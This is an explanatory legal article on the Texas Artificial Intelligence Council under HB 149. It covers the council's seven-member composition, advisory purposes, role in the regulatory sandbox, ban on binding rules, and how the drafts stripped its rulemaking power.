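# The Texas Artificial Intelligence Council: its advisory mandate and the limits on its powers

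## The law, the council and its members

The Texas Artificial Intelligence Council is a seven-member state body that studies artificial intelligence and gives advice on it, mainly to the legislature and state agencies. It cannot write binding rules for companies or agencies, fine anyone, or keep an AI system off the market. The Texas Legislature created the council in 2025 through House Bill 149 (HB 149), the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. People often confuse the council with the Public Sector AI Systems Advisory Board, a separate Texas body.

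The state attorney general, not the council, administers the prohibitions and fines in HB 149.

### What HB 149 covers and prohibits

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* is cited here as the enrolled bill, the final text that both chambers of the Texas Legislature passed and sent to the governor. It applies to anyone who advertises or does business in Texas, makes a product or service that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system in the state. A company with no Texas office can therefore fall under the act because Texans use its chatbot. The act defines an AI system as any machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect a physical or virtual environment. On its face, this definition covers spam filters as well as ChatGPT.

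The prohibitions are much narrower, because most of them depend on intent. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system in a way that deliberately aims to get people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. Nobody may develop or deploy one with intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class (race, sex, religion, disability and so on), and unequal results for different groups do not by themselves prove that intent. Two further bans require "sole intent". One covers systems meant to infringe people's rights under the US Constitution, and the other covers systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes. A developer who could show a second, lawful purpose might escape these two bans, though this is an inference from the wording that no court has tested. The act also bans chatbots intended to describe sexual conduct while posing as a child.

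Some provisions bind only government bodies, which may not use AI for social scoring, meaning rating people on their behavior or personal traits in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment. They also may not use AI to identify individuals from biometric data, or from images gathered online, without consent if the gathering would violate the person's legal rights. A government agency whose AI system deals with consumers must tell them that it is an AI, even when this is obvious, and health care providers have a similar duty toward patients. For these purposes, public universities and hospital districts do not count as government bodies.

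The act also overrides any city or county regulation of AI use. It amends the state's biometric privacy law, adding an exemption for training AI systems that will not identify individuals, which Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* singles out as likely to help companies building large models. The act also sets up a regulatory sandbox, in which approved participants may test AI systems for up to 36 months while the state waives some of its laws. The Texas Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state's technology agency, runs the sandbox.

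Few legislators voted against the bill. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican from Southlake, wrote it, and Senator Charles Schwertner sponsored it in the Senate. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) traces the concerns behind it to testimony before two House committees, one of them a select committee on AI. The House passed the bill on April 23, 2025, by 146 votes to 3. The Senate amended it and passed it on May 23 by 31 to 0, and the House accepted the Senate's changes on May 30 by 121 to 17.

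Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on June 22, 2025, while Congress was considering a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years and put federal funds at risk for states that disobeyed. In the message that the Office of the Texas Governor (2025) filed with the signed bill, Abbott wrote that he was signing because nobody could yet tell what federal law would be. If it barred enforcement, he would tell state agencies to protect Texas's federal funding. Such a ban would have affected the act's prohibitions and fines first, and would probably have affected the council least, since it has nothing to enforce.

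### The attorney general's powers

The attorney general has exclusive authority to enforce the prohibitions, with one exception for licensing agencies. Private citizens cannot sue under them, but consumers can file complaints through a page on the attorney general's website, which the act required by September 1, 2026. One complaint is enough for the attorney general to issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information before any lawsuit. The demand can cover the system's purpose, the kind of data used to train it, its known limitations and its safeguards.

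Before suing, the attorney general must send written notice of the violation and wait 60 days, and cannot sue if the recipient fixes the violation in that time and documents the fix in writing. For violations that remain, the civil penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 each if the court finds them curable and $80,000 to $200,000 each if it finds them incurable. The penalty for a continuing violation is $2,000 to $40,000 a day.

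Defendants have several protections besides the 60 days. The court presumes that they used reasonable care, though the state can rebut that presumption. A company has a defense against liability if it discovers its own violation through testing, including "red-team" exercises in which people attack a system to find its faults. It also has a defense if somebody else put its system to a prohibited use. The attorney general cannot collect a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed.

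The exception is for agencies that license people to work in a trade or profession. Such an agency can suspend or revoke a license, or impose a penalty of up to $100,000, but only if the person has been found to have violated the act and the attorney general has recommended further action.

The council has no part in enforcing the act's prohibitions and penalties. The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection*, which codifies them, never mentions the council. The council probably could not use the complaint page as a body, because the page is for consumers and the act defines a consumer as an individual Texan acting in a private or household capacity. A member could presumably file a complaint as an individual.

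The attorney general can also use laws other than HB 149 against AI companies. On October 23, 2026, Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, reported that Paxton brought the case under the state's deceptive trade practices laws and wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Neither that account nor Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, mentions HB 149. Paxton alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people toward suicide. HB 149 also covers encouraging suicide, but only if someone developed or deployed the system with that aim, which looks far harder to prove than that OpenAI misled consumers about safety.

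In the suit, Paxton has asked the court to make OpenAI obtain outside approval for new models. According to Klibanoff, a court-appointed evaluator would give that approval. The council, the expert AI body that the legislature created in 2025, does not review models before release as part of its functions.

### Seven members, three appointing officials

Under the Texas Legislature's *Chapter 554. Texas Artificial Intelligence Council*, the governor appoints three of the council's seven members, and the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the Texas House appoint two each, so no official appoints a majority. The governor also names the chair from among the seven members, while the council elects the vice chair. Members serve four-year terms, staggered so that three or four expire every two years.

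All seven council members must be "members of the public", a phrase the chapter does not define. The phrase most likely excludes sitting legislators and agency heads, because in 2023 the legislature expressly gave such officials seats on an earlier AI council but did not do so for this one. This too is an interpretation of the text, not a ruling.

Members must live in Texas and have knowledge or expertise in at least one of seven fields:

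- AI systems
- protecting data and people's privacy
- ethical questions in law or technology
- regulation and public policy
- managing the risks of AI
- making government more efficient and effective
- fair markets and anticompetitive conduct

This requirement is loose. Each member needs only "knowledge" of one listed field, not expertise, and the three appointing officials don't have to choose members from different fields. A council of seven public policy specialists, none of whom had ever worked on an AI system, would be lawful. The chapter lets the council fill such gaps by setting up an advisory board of outside experts in technical, ethical and regulatory matters, but the board is optional and would advise a council whose own role is advisory.

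The council may hire an executive director and other staff, but it doesn't have to. The legislature attached it to DIR for everyday support, and the two must sign a memorandum of understanding that sets out what support the council needs and how DIR recovers its administrative expenses. Chapter 554 gives DIR no say over what the council studies or concludes, so the attachment appears to be purely administrative. The council still depends on DIR for much of its day-to-day operation, at least until it has its own staff.

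The chapter does not specify a quorum, a meeting schedule or pay for members, and HB 149 sets no deadline for the three officials to make their first appointments.

### The advisory council of 2023

Texas had created an earlier AI council, the Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council, through House Bill 2060, which Capriglione and Senator Tan Parker wrote. The bill passed the House by 137 to 10 and the Senate by 30 to 1 in the spring of 2023. It took effect on June 13 of that year, according to LegiScan's *TX HB2060* (2023).

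That council also had seven seats, but three went to lawmakers and officials. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2060* gave them to a House member, a senator, and the executive director of DIR or a stand-in, with the two legislators as co-chairs. The governor filled the other four with an academic in ethics, an academic in AI, an expert on police use of AI, and an expert in constitutional and legal rights. So the 2023 law guaranteed a mix of expertise that HB 149 leaves to the people making the appointments. Members of the earlier council received no pay or reimbursement for expenses.

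DeShong's *Capriglione and Parker to Co-Chair AI Advisory Council* lists the full membership. Capriglione and Parker, who authored the bill, co-chaired the council, and Amanda Crawford represented DIR. The governor appointed John Bash, a former US attorney; Mark Stone, chief information officer of the Texas A&M University System; Dean Teffer, a cybersecurity expert; and Angela Wilkins, who ran a computing and AI institute at Rice University.

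The earlier council had a narrower subject than the present one. It looked only at AI in state government, and mostly at what the act called "automated decision systems", meaning algorithms that make or support government decisions. Every agency in the executive and legislative branches had to file an inventory of these systems by July 1, 2024. The required details included each system's input data, its cost, any known bias, whether anyone independent had tested it, and whether it made final decisions with no human involved. The council was to review the inventories for their effects on Texans' rights, consider whether the state needed a code of ethics for AI, and recommend steps that agencies could take without new legislation. Its report to the legislature was due on December 1, 2024.

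The advisory council created by HB 2060 started late. The bill called for appointments by October 1, 2023 and a first meeting by November 1, but the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Four To Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council* (2024) is dated February 23, 2024. That was nearly five months past the appointment deadline and one week before the council had to settle the form of the inventories. The council then moved quickly. Four agencies testified on March 21, among them the transportation department and the Teacher Retirement System, and the Texas Senate's *Texas AI Advisory Council Advances AI Governance* (2024) describes the code of ethics as a main focus of the council's mandate. The council met again in May, and six more agencies followed in June, including the state police and the prison system, according to TAHP's *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council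 Meeting 06.06.24* (2024), a notice from a health insurers' trade group. The missing deadline in HB 149 is a weakness, because even a council with fixed deadlines and two sitting legislators to press for it lost nearly five months.

HB 2060 also set the date for the 2023 council's abolition, January 1, 2025, one month after its report was due. Digital Policy Alert's *Terminated Act relating to the creation of the artificial intelligence advisory council*, an entry in a tracker of technology laws, records the abolition on that date. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, a 2025 law on government use of AI, is consistent with this, since it put a new Subchapter S into Chapter 2054 of the Government Code, where the old council's Subchapter S had been. The present council is therefore a new body. It came into legal existence exactly a year after the old one ended, and Chapter 554 sets no date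 for its abolition.

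## What the council may study, recommend and teach

The opening section of Chapter 554, section 554.001, lists eleven purposes for which the legislature created the council. Two later sections allow it to issue reports and require it to train public employees. The purposes cover subjects from product liability to censorship by technology companies, but in nearly all of them the council's role is to study a subject or give advice on it.

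### Ethics, public safety and individual freedoms

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Artificial Intelligence Council*, the codified text of Chapter 554, says the council's first purpose is to "ensure" that AI systems in Texas are ethical and that developers build them in the public's best interest. "Ensure" sounds much stronger than advice, but the chapter gives the council no means of ensuring either, since the council cannot inspect a company's system or make a developer meet an ethical standard. Judging from the rest of the chapter, the purpose probably states the aim of the council's advice.

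The next purpose also begins with "ensure", but it specifies the means. The council is to identify problems and make recommendations to the legislature on the Penal Code and Chapter 82 of the Civil Practice and Remedies Code, so that AI does not harm public safety or undermine individual freedoms. The Penal Code is the state's main criminal code. Chapter 82 governs product liability, meaning lawsuits against makers and sellers of defective products that hurt people or damage property. The council can therefore advise on when a person who does harm with AI should face prosecution and when a company whose AI does harm should have to pay for it. For example, it might consider whether a chatbot counts as a product.

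The council's advice on the Penal Code could also change the scope of HB 149. The enrolled bill bans building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes, and it uses two Penal Code offenses to define that content. Its ban on chatbots that pose as children uses the Penal Code's definition of "sexual conduct." If the council found a gap in those sections and the legislature closed it, the matching prohibitions in HB 149 would probably widen too.

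The council may also advise on law beyond the Penal Code and Chapter 82, which the legislature seems to have named as priorities rather than limits. Another of its purposes is to offer the legislature guidance and recommendations on the ethical and legal use of AI in general, which would allow advice on privacy, employment or HB 149 itself.

### Laws that impede innovation, and the regulatory study

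The council is also to identify existing laws and regulations that impede innovation in AI and to recommend "appropriate reforms". A licensing law that lets only a human professional do a certain task would be a natural candidate. The council could also recommend loosening HB 149, the act that created it. Chapter 554 does not specify how to weigh innovation against the protection a law provides, so the members would have to decide that themselves.

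This work overlaps with another of the council's purposes, which is to study the "current regulatory environment" for AI systems and publish the results. The study is the only work that the chapter expressly directs the council to publish. Its scope is left open, so it could cover Texas law alone or federal law and other states' laws as well. The chapter requires no updates and sets no deadline, whereas the 2023 advisory council had a fixed date for its report.

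The study has no deadline, but the Texas Legislature meets in regular session only in odd-numbered years. If the study misses the 2027 session, lawmakers may not be able to act on it until 2029, unless the governor calls a special session. The council is in a poor position to finish in time. Tony Sauerhoff, who heads DIR and is the state's chief information officer, told DIR's board in the summer of 2026 that appointments to the council were still pending, according to GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026) reported in June that the council had issued no guidance.

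### Efficiency in state government

Two of the council's purposes are to analyze how AI could make state government more efficient and effective, and to make recommendations to "applicable state agencies" on using it. Chapter 554 does not define that phrase, so the council can probably make them to any state agency. This part of its work does not cover cities, counties or school districts.

The council could draw on information that DIR collects about state agencies' use of AI. HB 149 requires DIR to collect an evaluation of how each agency uses AI or is considering using it, and it adds AI systems to the inventory in a regular review of agencies' technology. DIR had already included questions about AI in the 2026 review, asking whether agencies' business software uses AI, whether any of it needs heightened scrutiny and what the agencies do to reduce the risks. Every agency took part, and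 DIR expected to finish a report in the fall, according to GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*. HB 149 does not require DIR to share these results with the council, but DIR would have little reason to withhold them from a body it supports.

HB 149 gives a similar task to the Sunset Advisory Commission, which reviews state agencies and considers whether Texas still needs them. The commission must assess how an agency uses AI and whether that helps or hinders the agency's mission. An agency has more reason to listen to the commission than to the council, since a bad sunset review can threaten the agency's existence.

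### Regulatory capture and censorship

The council is also to evaluate possible "regulatory capture", in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. The chapter gives two examples, undue influence by technology companies and disproportionate burdens on smaller innovators "caused by the use of artificial intelligence systems". The last phrase is puzzling, because capture usually hurts small companies through rules that cost them more than they cost large rivals, not through anyone's use of AI. But the examples follow the word "including", so they probably do not limit the council. It could presumably study a large AI company's lobbying for a licensing requirement that its small competitors could not afford to meet.

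A related purpose is to evaluate how technology companies influence other companies and to determine whether tools or processes exist that are "designed to censor competitors or users" through AI. A search engine whose AI demotes a rival's products might qualify, as might a social network whose AI suppresses certain political opinions. The word "designed" narrows the category, because a spam filter that removes lawful posts by mistake was not designed to censor anyone. The council can look into AI censorship even though none of HB 149's prohibitions specifically targets it.

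The council would struggle to establish whether a company deliberately censors people, though. An investigator would usually need internal documents to determine what a company designed its filter to do, and the council, unlike the attorney general, has no power to demand them. It would have to rely on published research, former employees willing to talk and whatever companies chose to hand over. Companies could easily dispute a finding of deliberate censorship based on such weak evidence.

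### Optional reports and required training

Section 554.101 says twice that the council "may" issue reports. It may report to the legislature on the use of AI in Texas, and it may report on four subjects:

- whether AI systems in Texas comply with state law
- the ethical implications of deploying them
- data privacy and security
- liability and other legal risks

Unlike the efficiency work, these reports can cover AI anywhere in Texas, including both landlords' tenant-screening software and state agencies' chatbots.

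Reporting on compliance is the closest the council comes to policing companies. The statement of intent in the Senate Research Center's May 2025 analysis described a stronger role for the council, to "oversee compliance". Under the enacted text, the council can report that a system appears to break Texas law, but the report would have no legal effect on the company. The attorney general might read it, and a consumer might cite it in a complaint.

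The council does not have to issue any reports under this section, but it does have to provide training. Under Section 554.102, it "shall" conduct training programs on the use of AI for state agencies and local governments. The Legislative Budget Board, which estimates what bills will cost, also treated the training as a requirement in its *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025).

Chapter 554 requires little training from the council. It does not set the number, length or content of sessions, and it does not require anyone to attend. One short course a year would arguably be enough. A different law requires certain state and local employees to complete AI training every year, but DIR certifies those courses. HB 149 also excuses state agencies from some duties that the legislature has not funded. The council's training is the only service that Chapter 554 provides to cities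 and counties. It would presumably teach them how to use AI, not how to regulate it, because HB 149 overrides local rules on AI use.

The eleven purposes are harder to classify because the chapter uses neither "may" nor "shall" for them. The legislature "created" the council "to" do these things. The Senate Research Center normally writes that a bill "requires" or "authorizes" something, but for this list it wrote only that the council "is created to serve certain purposes". A council that never began the regulatory study would be neglecting one of its purposes, but it would be difficult to show that it had broken the law, because the study has no deadline. No court has considered the question.

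| The council's work | Wording in the act | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations on the Penal Code and product liability | Purpose | Legislature |
| Guidance on ethical and legal use of AI | Purpose | Legislature |
| Reforms of laws that impede innovation | Purpose | Not stated |
| Recommendations on efficiency | Purpose | State agencies |
| Evaluations of regulatory capture and censorship | Purpose | Not stated |
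| Study of the regulatory environment | Purpose | The public, through publication |
| Reports on the use of AI in Texas | "May" | Legislature |
| Reports on compliance, ethics, privacy and security, and liability | "May" | Not stated |
| Training | "Shall" | State agencies and local governments |
| Improvements to the regulatory sandbox | Purpose | Not stated |
| Removal of a company from the sandbox | "May" | DIR |

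When the act does not name a recipient for the council's findings, the council could report them to the legislature, as long as they concern the use of AI in Texas. Nobody has to respond to this work. The legislature does not have to hold a hearing or vote on a recommendation, and an agency that rejects the council's advice does not have to explain why. The council's influence would depend on whether legislators and agency heads found its work useful, and probably on how close its members were to the three officials who appointed them.

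### The regulatory sandbox

The council's most practical role is in the regulatory sandbox. Chapter 553, codified in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025), requires DIR to create the program "in consultation with the council". DIR presumably must ask for and consider the council's views, but the chapter does not require it to follow them. No other provision of HB 149 requires a public body to seek the council's opinion.

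Once the program exists, a company applies to join on a form that DIR prescribes by rule. The company must describe its system and what it is for, assess the possible effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, explain how it would limit any harm during the test, and prove that it complies with any applicable federal AI laws. The application then needs approval from DIR and from any "applicable agency", meaning a state department that would normally regulate that kind of business. A company testing an AI insurance agent, for instance, would probably need approval from the Texas Department of Insurance. The council has no vote, and DIR does not have to show it the applications.

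An approved company can test its system without the license or registration it would otherwise need, and DIR can extend the test past the 36-month limit for good cause. During the test, neither the attorney general nor a state agency can punish the company for breaking a law the state has waived. The prohibitions in HB 149 always apply, so a company that built a chatbot to encourage suicide would have no protection. DIR also expected to supply computing power. It told the Legislative Budget Board that cloud hosting and computing would cost $2 million a year and that each system in the sandbox could cost between $50,000 and $400,000.

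Each company must send DIR a quarterly report with figures on its system's performance, an update on how the system reduces risks, and feedback from consumers and others affected by the test. DIR must keep trade secrets and other sensitive information confidential. Once a year, DIR reports to the legislature on how many companies are taking part, how their systems have performed and what changes to the law it recommends.

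HB 149 does not specify what information about the sandbox DIR must give the council, or when. One of the council's purposes is to "receive reports" from DIR about the sandbox, but Chapter 553 only requires DIR to send its annual report to the legislature. DIR could reasonably argue that giving the council a copy of that report is enough. The companies' quarterly reports would be far more useful to the council, but DIR might decide that its duty of confidentiality prevents it from sharing them in full.

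This gap matters because the council may recommend that DIR remove a company from the sandbox. To do so, it must find that the company's AI system does one of three things:

- poses an undue risk to public safety or welfare
- violates a federal law or regulation
- violates a state law or regulation that the state has not waived under the program

The council could hardly make such a finding from an annual summary. An applicable agency can make the same recommendation on the same grounds, and would usually know more because it oversees the company with DIR.

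DIR makes the decision. Chapter 553 never expressly gives it the power to remove a company, but a recommendation to remove one would make little sense if DIR lacked that power. The chapter does not set a deadline for DIR to decide or require it to give the council a reason for refusing. The limits in Chapter 554, the council's own chapter, also make it disputable whether the council can use its sandbox powers under Chapter 553 at all. That doubt does not extend to recommending improvements to the program, because Chapter 554 itself makes this one of the council's purposes.

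The sandbox does not appear to have opened. Driscoll wrote in June 2026 that no participants had been announced, and HB 149 sets no deadline for DIR to start it. DIR does run an AI sandbox, and had begun working with six state agencies in it by the summer of 2026, but GovTech identifies that as a separate program under Senate Bill 1964. That program is for temporary tests by DIR's eligible customers (Counsel Stack, *Artificial Intelligence System Sandbox Program*, 2026), while the HB 149 sandbox is for private companies.

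DIR's plans suggest that the public-sector program has come first. GovTech's *DIR Plan Highlights AI, Procurement and Cloud Expansion*, an account of the strategic plan that DIR submitted on June 1, mentions a public-sector sandbox but not one for companies. This is weak evidence, since the article may have left the second program out. GovTech's *DIR LAR Shows Shift From Cybersecurity Expansion to AI* reports that DIR's budget request for 2028 and 2029 lists running AI "sandbox programs", in the plural, among its responsibilities, which suggests that DIR still counts the program for companies as one of them.

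DIR had almost certainly not consulted the council by the summer of 2026, because the appointments were still pending. It could wait for the appointments before designing the sandbox program, but that would also keep companies waiting. If it goes ahead alone, it will have skipped the consultation that HB 149 requires, and the council will only be able to suggest changes to rules that are already written.

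## The ban on binding rules and the other limits on its power

Chapter 554 ends with a short list of things the council may not do. In section 554.103, the Texas Legislature barred it from doing any of the following:

- "adopt rules or promulgate guidance that is binding for any entity"
- "interfere with or override the operation of a state agency"
- "perform a duty or exercise a power not granted by this chapter"

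### What the limits exclude and what they leave

The ban on binding rules keeps the council from acting as a regulator. For example, the council cannot require companies to test hiring software for bias or state agencies to label letters written by AI. The ban applies to rules that bind "any entity", a phrase broad enough to cover companies, charities, cities and agencies. The phrase may not cover an individual programmer, but the council could not bind individuals either, because nothing in Chapter 554 gives it that power.

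The council may still issue guidance that nobody has to follow. Ropes & Gray's *Navigating TRAIGA* (2025), a law firm's summary of the act, likewise says the council may issue non-binding reports and guidance but has no rulemaking authority. AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, wrongly describes the council as a body set up "to regulate AI."

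The council may use only the powers that Chapter 554 grants, so even its non-binding guidance needs a basis in the chapter. The chapter provides for guidance to the legislature and recommendations to state agencies, but it does not mention guidance to companies. The council could probably still advise companies by publishing a report on one of its four permitted subjects. For instance, a checklist for employers that use AI to screen job applicants would fit in a report on compliance with Texas law.

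The ban on overriding state agencies means the council cannot cancel an agency's contract for an AI system, switch the system off or reverse a decision the agency made with it. The council also may not "interfere" with agencies, a vaguer term that the chapter does not define. An unwelcome recommendation can hardly count as interference, since making recommendations to agencies is one of the council's purposes. Repeated demands for records and staff time might count, especially if they disrupted the agency's work. The ban also covers DIR, so the council cannot give orders to the agency that supports it.

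The council has only the powers that the chapter grants, and this limit matters most for powers it might claim by implication. Texas courts generally let a state body use powers that it reasonably needs to carry out its express duties. The council could therefore argue that it needs the power to demand internal documents from technology companies for its work on censorship. The express limit makes that argument much harder to win.

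Section 554.103 sets no penalty for breaking these limits. If the council issued a "rule" anyway, companies could presumably ignore it.

### How the drafts changed

The council would have had much more power under HB 1709, Capriglione's first version of the act. He introduced it on December 23, 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act was introduced to the State House*. The Texas Legislature's text of the bill attached the council to the governor's office and let it adopt rules "necessary to administer its duties." These could include standards for developing and deploying AI ethically, and guidelines for evaluating the safety, privacy and fairness of AI systems. A state agency could also ask the council for a written advisory opinion, such as on whether an AI system complied with Texas law.

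On March 14, 2025, Capriglione replaced HB 1709, which would have let the council make rules, with HB 149. As introduced, HB 149 barred the council from issuing rules, binding guidance or "anything construed as regulations or guidance on any entity or agency." MultiState's analysis of the rewrite, *Texas AI Bill 2.0*, took this to mean regulatory guidance, a slightly narrower ban than the words suggest. The bill also directed the council to make recommendations to state agencies, which an agency could easily have construed as guidance. Another provision limited the council's duties to "providing evaluations" and ended there with a comma, so the sentence was apparently unfinished when the bill was filed.

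A House committee fixed both problems. Its substitute banned only binding guidance, according to the committee's bill analysis, and replaced the unfinished sentence with a ban on powers that the chapter does not grant. Section 554.103 already appears in its final wording in the Texas Legislature's text of the version that the House passed on April 23.

| Version | Rules and guidance | May "investigate" technology companies' influence? | Role in the sandbox | Seats |
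|---|---|---|---|---|
| HB 1709, December 2024 | May adopt rules, including standards for ethical AI, and give agencies advisory opinions | Yes | Receives applications | 10 |
| HB 149 as introduced, March 2025 | No rules, and no guidance even if non-binding | Yes | Receives applications and monitors the program | 10 |
| House version, April 2025 | No rules or binding guidance | Yes | Monitors the program | 10 |
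| Enrolled bill, May 2025 | No rules or binding guidance | No | Receives reports from DIR | 7 |

The Senate made the last cuts. It received the bill on April 24, and its Business and Commerce Committee approved a substitute 11 to 0 and reported it on May 21, according to the Texas Legislature's copy. The substitute contains every change in the table's last row. Senators must have settled on these changes by May 20, because a Senate Research Center analysis of that date describes a seven-member council. The full Senate left Chapter 554 as the committee had written it.

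Deleting "investigate" probably changed little in practice, because no version of the bill let the council demand documents, but it does make it harder to argue that the council has an implied power to do so. The change to the sandbox matters more, because a council assigned to monitor the program could have pressed DIR for details.

The cut from ten seats to seven removed two seats for nonvoting legislators and one of the governor's four appointees. The governor would have chosen four of the eight voting members and now chooses three of seven.

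The Senate committee also removed one of the council's sources of information. Under the House version, a company that fixed a violation to avoid a lawsuit had to notify both the council and the attorney general, but the enacted law requires it to notify only the attorney general.

The Senate made the council stronger in one respect. The House version let the council recommend removing a company from the sandbox only if an applicable agency had found a problem with the company's system. The Senate committee's version let the council make that finding itself.

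### Who objected to the rulemaking power

The most prominent critic of the rulemaking power was Dean W. Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. His essay *Texas Plows Ahead* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025) argued that HB 1709 would create "the most powerful AI regulator in America," mainly because it would let the council issue binding standards for ethical AI. He contrasted this with the narrow rulemaking authority that SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given its regulator.

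According to *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* (Meyer, 2025), Ball also called the council's powers "comical" because it was to look for censorship and for laws that held back AI, when he thought the bill itself would cause both problems.

Unlike Ball, *Texas Moves to Regulate AI*, a news summary of HB 1709, described the council's ethical guidelines as non-binding. The bill's text favors Ball's reading, since it listed the ethical standards among the "rules" the council could adopt, and rules that a state body adopts under a statute are normally binding. But he probably overstated how strong the council would have been. Its rules had to align with existing state law on AI, technology, data security and consumer protection. The bill's fines were also for violations of a different chapter, so a company that broke one of the council's ethical standards might not have faced a fine.

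Other critics attacked the bill as a whole. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from Alphabet and Microsoft, told Meyer that the bill was "state-level overreach" and that any such measures should be federal. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology defended the bill, saying it was much less burdensome than the European Union's AI Act, and wanted parts of it to be tougher. But Meyer does not report him defending the council's power to make rules, so his support for the bill is weak evidence that he wanted the council to have it.

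In coverage of the rewrite, Capriglione gave no reason for dropping the rulemaking power in particular. Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas* reported that he had defended HB 1709 in February 2025, saying Texans had "valid reasons" to demand accountability for AI. When he replaced the bill a month later, he did not immediately respond to the outlet. Spencer Ward, who directed the legislature's Innovation and Technology Caucus, said the new bill better reflected what various groups had told its drafters over the preceding months. In April, Capriglione told NY1 (2025) that the work had been "a delicate balancing act" between innovation and the risks of AI.

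*The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* gives a more political explanation for the cuts. It says the technology lobby became determined to stop AI rules after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, and that Republican legislators adjusted to the new political mood. The timing fits, and Pluribus News reported that criticism from free-market groups had more influence under the new administration. Neither account shows that anyone lobbied against the council specifically. The rewrite also removed most of HB 1709's duties for companies, so the rulemaking power may simply have been dropped along with them.

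The critics mostly welcomed the rewrite. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it a "sensible course correction." Dallas Innovates reported that Ball later told an audience the earlier draft had dismayed him partly because it created a "centralized regulator." He also said the final law had a lighter touch.

Even after the council lost its rulemaking power, Texas Policy Research, a group that favors limited government, recommended in *HB 149* that legislators vote no unless they amended the bill. The group feared that even an advisory council would expand its role over time, and it wanted to remove the council's open-ended responsibility for "ethics." The concern is reasonable, since "ethics" could cover almost anything, but section 554.103 prevents the council from using that breadth to claim broad powers unless the legislature changes the law.

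### Open questions about the wording

No court has interpreted section 554.103. The readings below are inferences from the text, its drafting history and general Texas law.

It is unclear whether "binding" describes only "guidance" or also "rules." If it describes only guidance, the council may not adopt rules of any kind, and a strict reader could object even to internal procedures such as a quorum rule or a conflict-of-interest policy. The grammar slightly favors this reading, because "adopt rules" and "promulgate guidance that is binding" each have their own verb.

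The council can probably set its own procedures in either case. The Texas Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules, excludes statements about only an agency's internal management from its definition of a "rule." HB 149 does not adopt that definition, but a court would probably find it persuasive. If the ban covered internal procedures, the seven-member council could not decide how many members it needs for a vote.

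Chapter 553 lets the council recommend removing a company from the sandbox program and requires DIR to consult the council when it creates the program. But Section 554.103 bars the council from using any power that "this chapter," meaning Chapter 554, does not grant. Read literally, that section takes away the power to recommend removals. The drafters seem to have known how to refer to more than one chapter, since they wrote "this subtitle" in the act's general provisions.

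A court would probably still let the council use its sandbox powers. Under the Code Construction Act, which guides Texas courts in reading the state's codes, courts presume that the legislature intended an entire statute to be effective. The literal reading would make the council's power to recommend removals meaningless, even though the legislature passed both chapters in the same bill. Under the act, courts should also give effect to both a general provision and a specific one if they can, and usually prefer the specific one if they cannot. The power to recommend removals is the more specific provision here.

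The drafting history supports the same answer. In May 2025 the Senate committee rewrote the removal provision so that the council could make its own findings, and left section 554.103 unchanged. Senators are unlikely to have strengthened a power they believed the council could not use.

HB 149 also has its own rule of construction, which requires courts to read the whole subtitle broadly to promote purposes such as protecting people from foreseeable risks. The introduced bill applied that rule only to the prohibitions and their enforcement, and the House committee extended it to the sandbox and the council. The rule helps the council a little, but it cannot override an express limit on the council's power.

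The literal reading would also bar the council from performing duties that other laws impose on public bodies in general, such as answering requests for public records, and the legislature can hardly have meant that.

DIR's duty to consult the council is easier to justify, because Chapter 554 itself lets the council recommend improvements to the sandbox, and advising DIR while it designs the sandbox is close to the same thing.

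The council's advice could matter in court without binding anyone. Under section 552.105(e) of the Texas law, a court may not hold a company liable if it discovered its own violation by "following guidelines set by applicable state agencies." If the council's guidance counted as such guidelines, companies would have a strong reason to follow it voluntarily.

The council probably does not count as an "applicable agency" under section 552.105. The act defines that term only for the sandbox chapter, so the definition does not control section 552.105, but "applicable" most naturally means the same kind of business regulator there. HB 149 also repeatedly distinguishes the council from state agencies. It directs the council to train state agencies and not to interfere with them, and it gives the power to recommend removals to "the council or an applicable agency."

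An agency could get around this by adopting the council's advice as its own. If the Texas Department of Insurance published a council checklist as its guidelines for insurers, an insurer that found a violation by following the checklist would have a good claim to the defense. The defense would then depend on the department's decision to publish the checklist, which the council could not compel.

The council might also affect liability unintentionally. The same section protects a company that discovers a violation through feedback from a developer, a deployer or any "other person who believes a violation has occurred." The Code Construction Act generally counts government bodies as persons. So if the council wrote to tell a company that its chatbot appeared to break the law, and the company had not known, the letter could arguably give the company a defense. If the council wanted the attorney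 general to win a case, it might do better to contact the attorney general before writing to the company.

### Example: a state chatbot that does not disclose that it is AI

Suppose the council learns that a state agency's chatbot, which answers questions about unemployment benefits, never tells users that it is an AI. HB 149 requires government agencies to disclose this in a clear, plain-language notice. The problem would be easy to fix, because the agency can provide the notice through a link to a separate web page.

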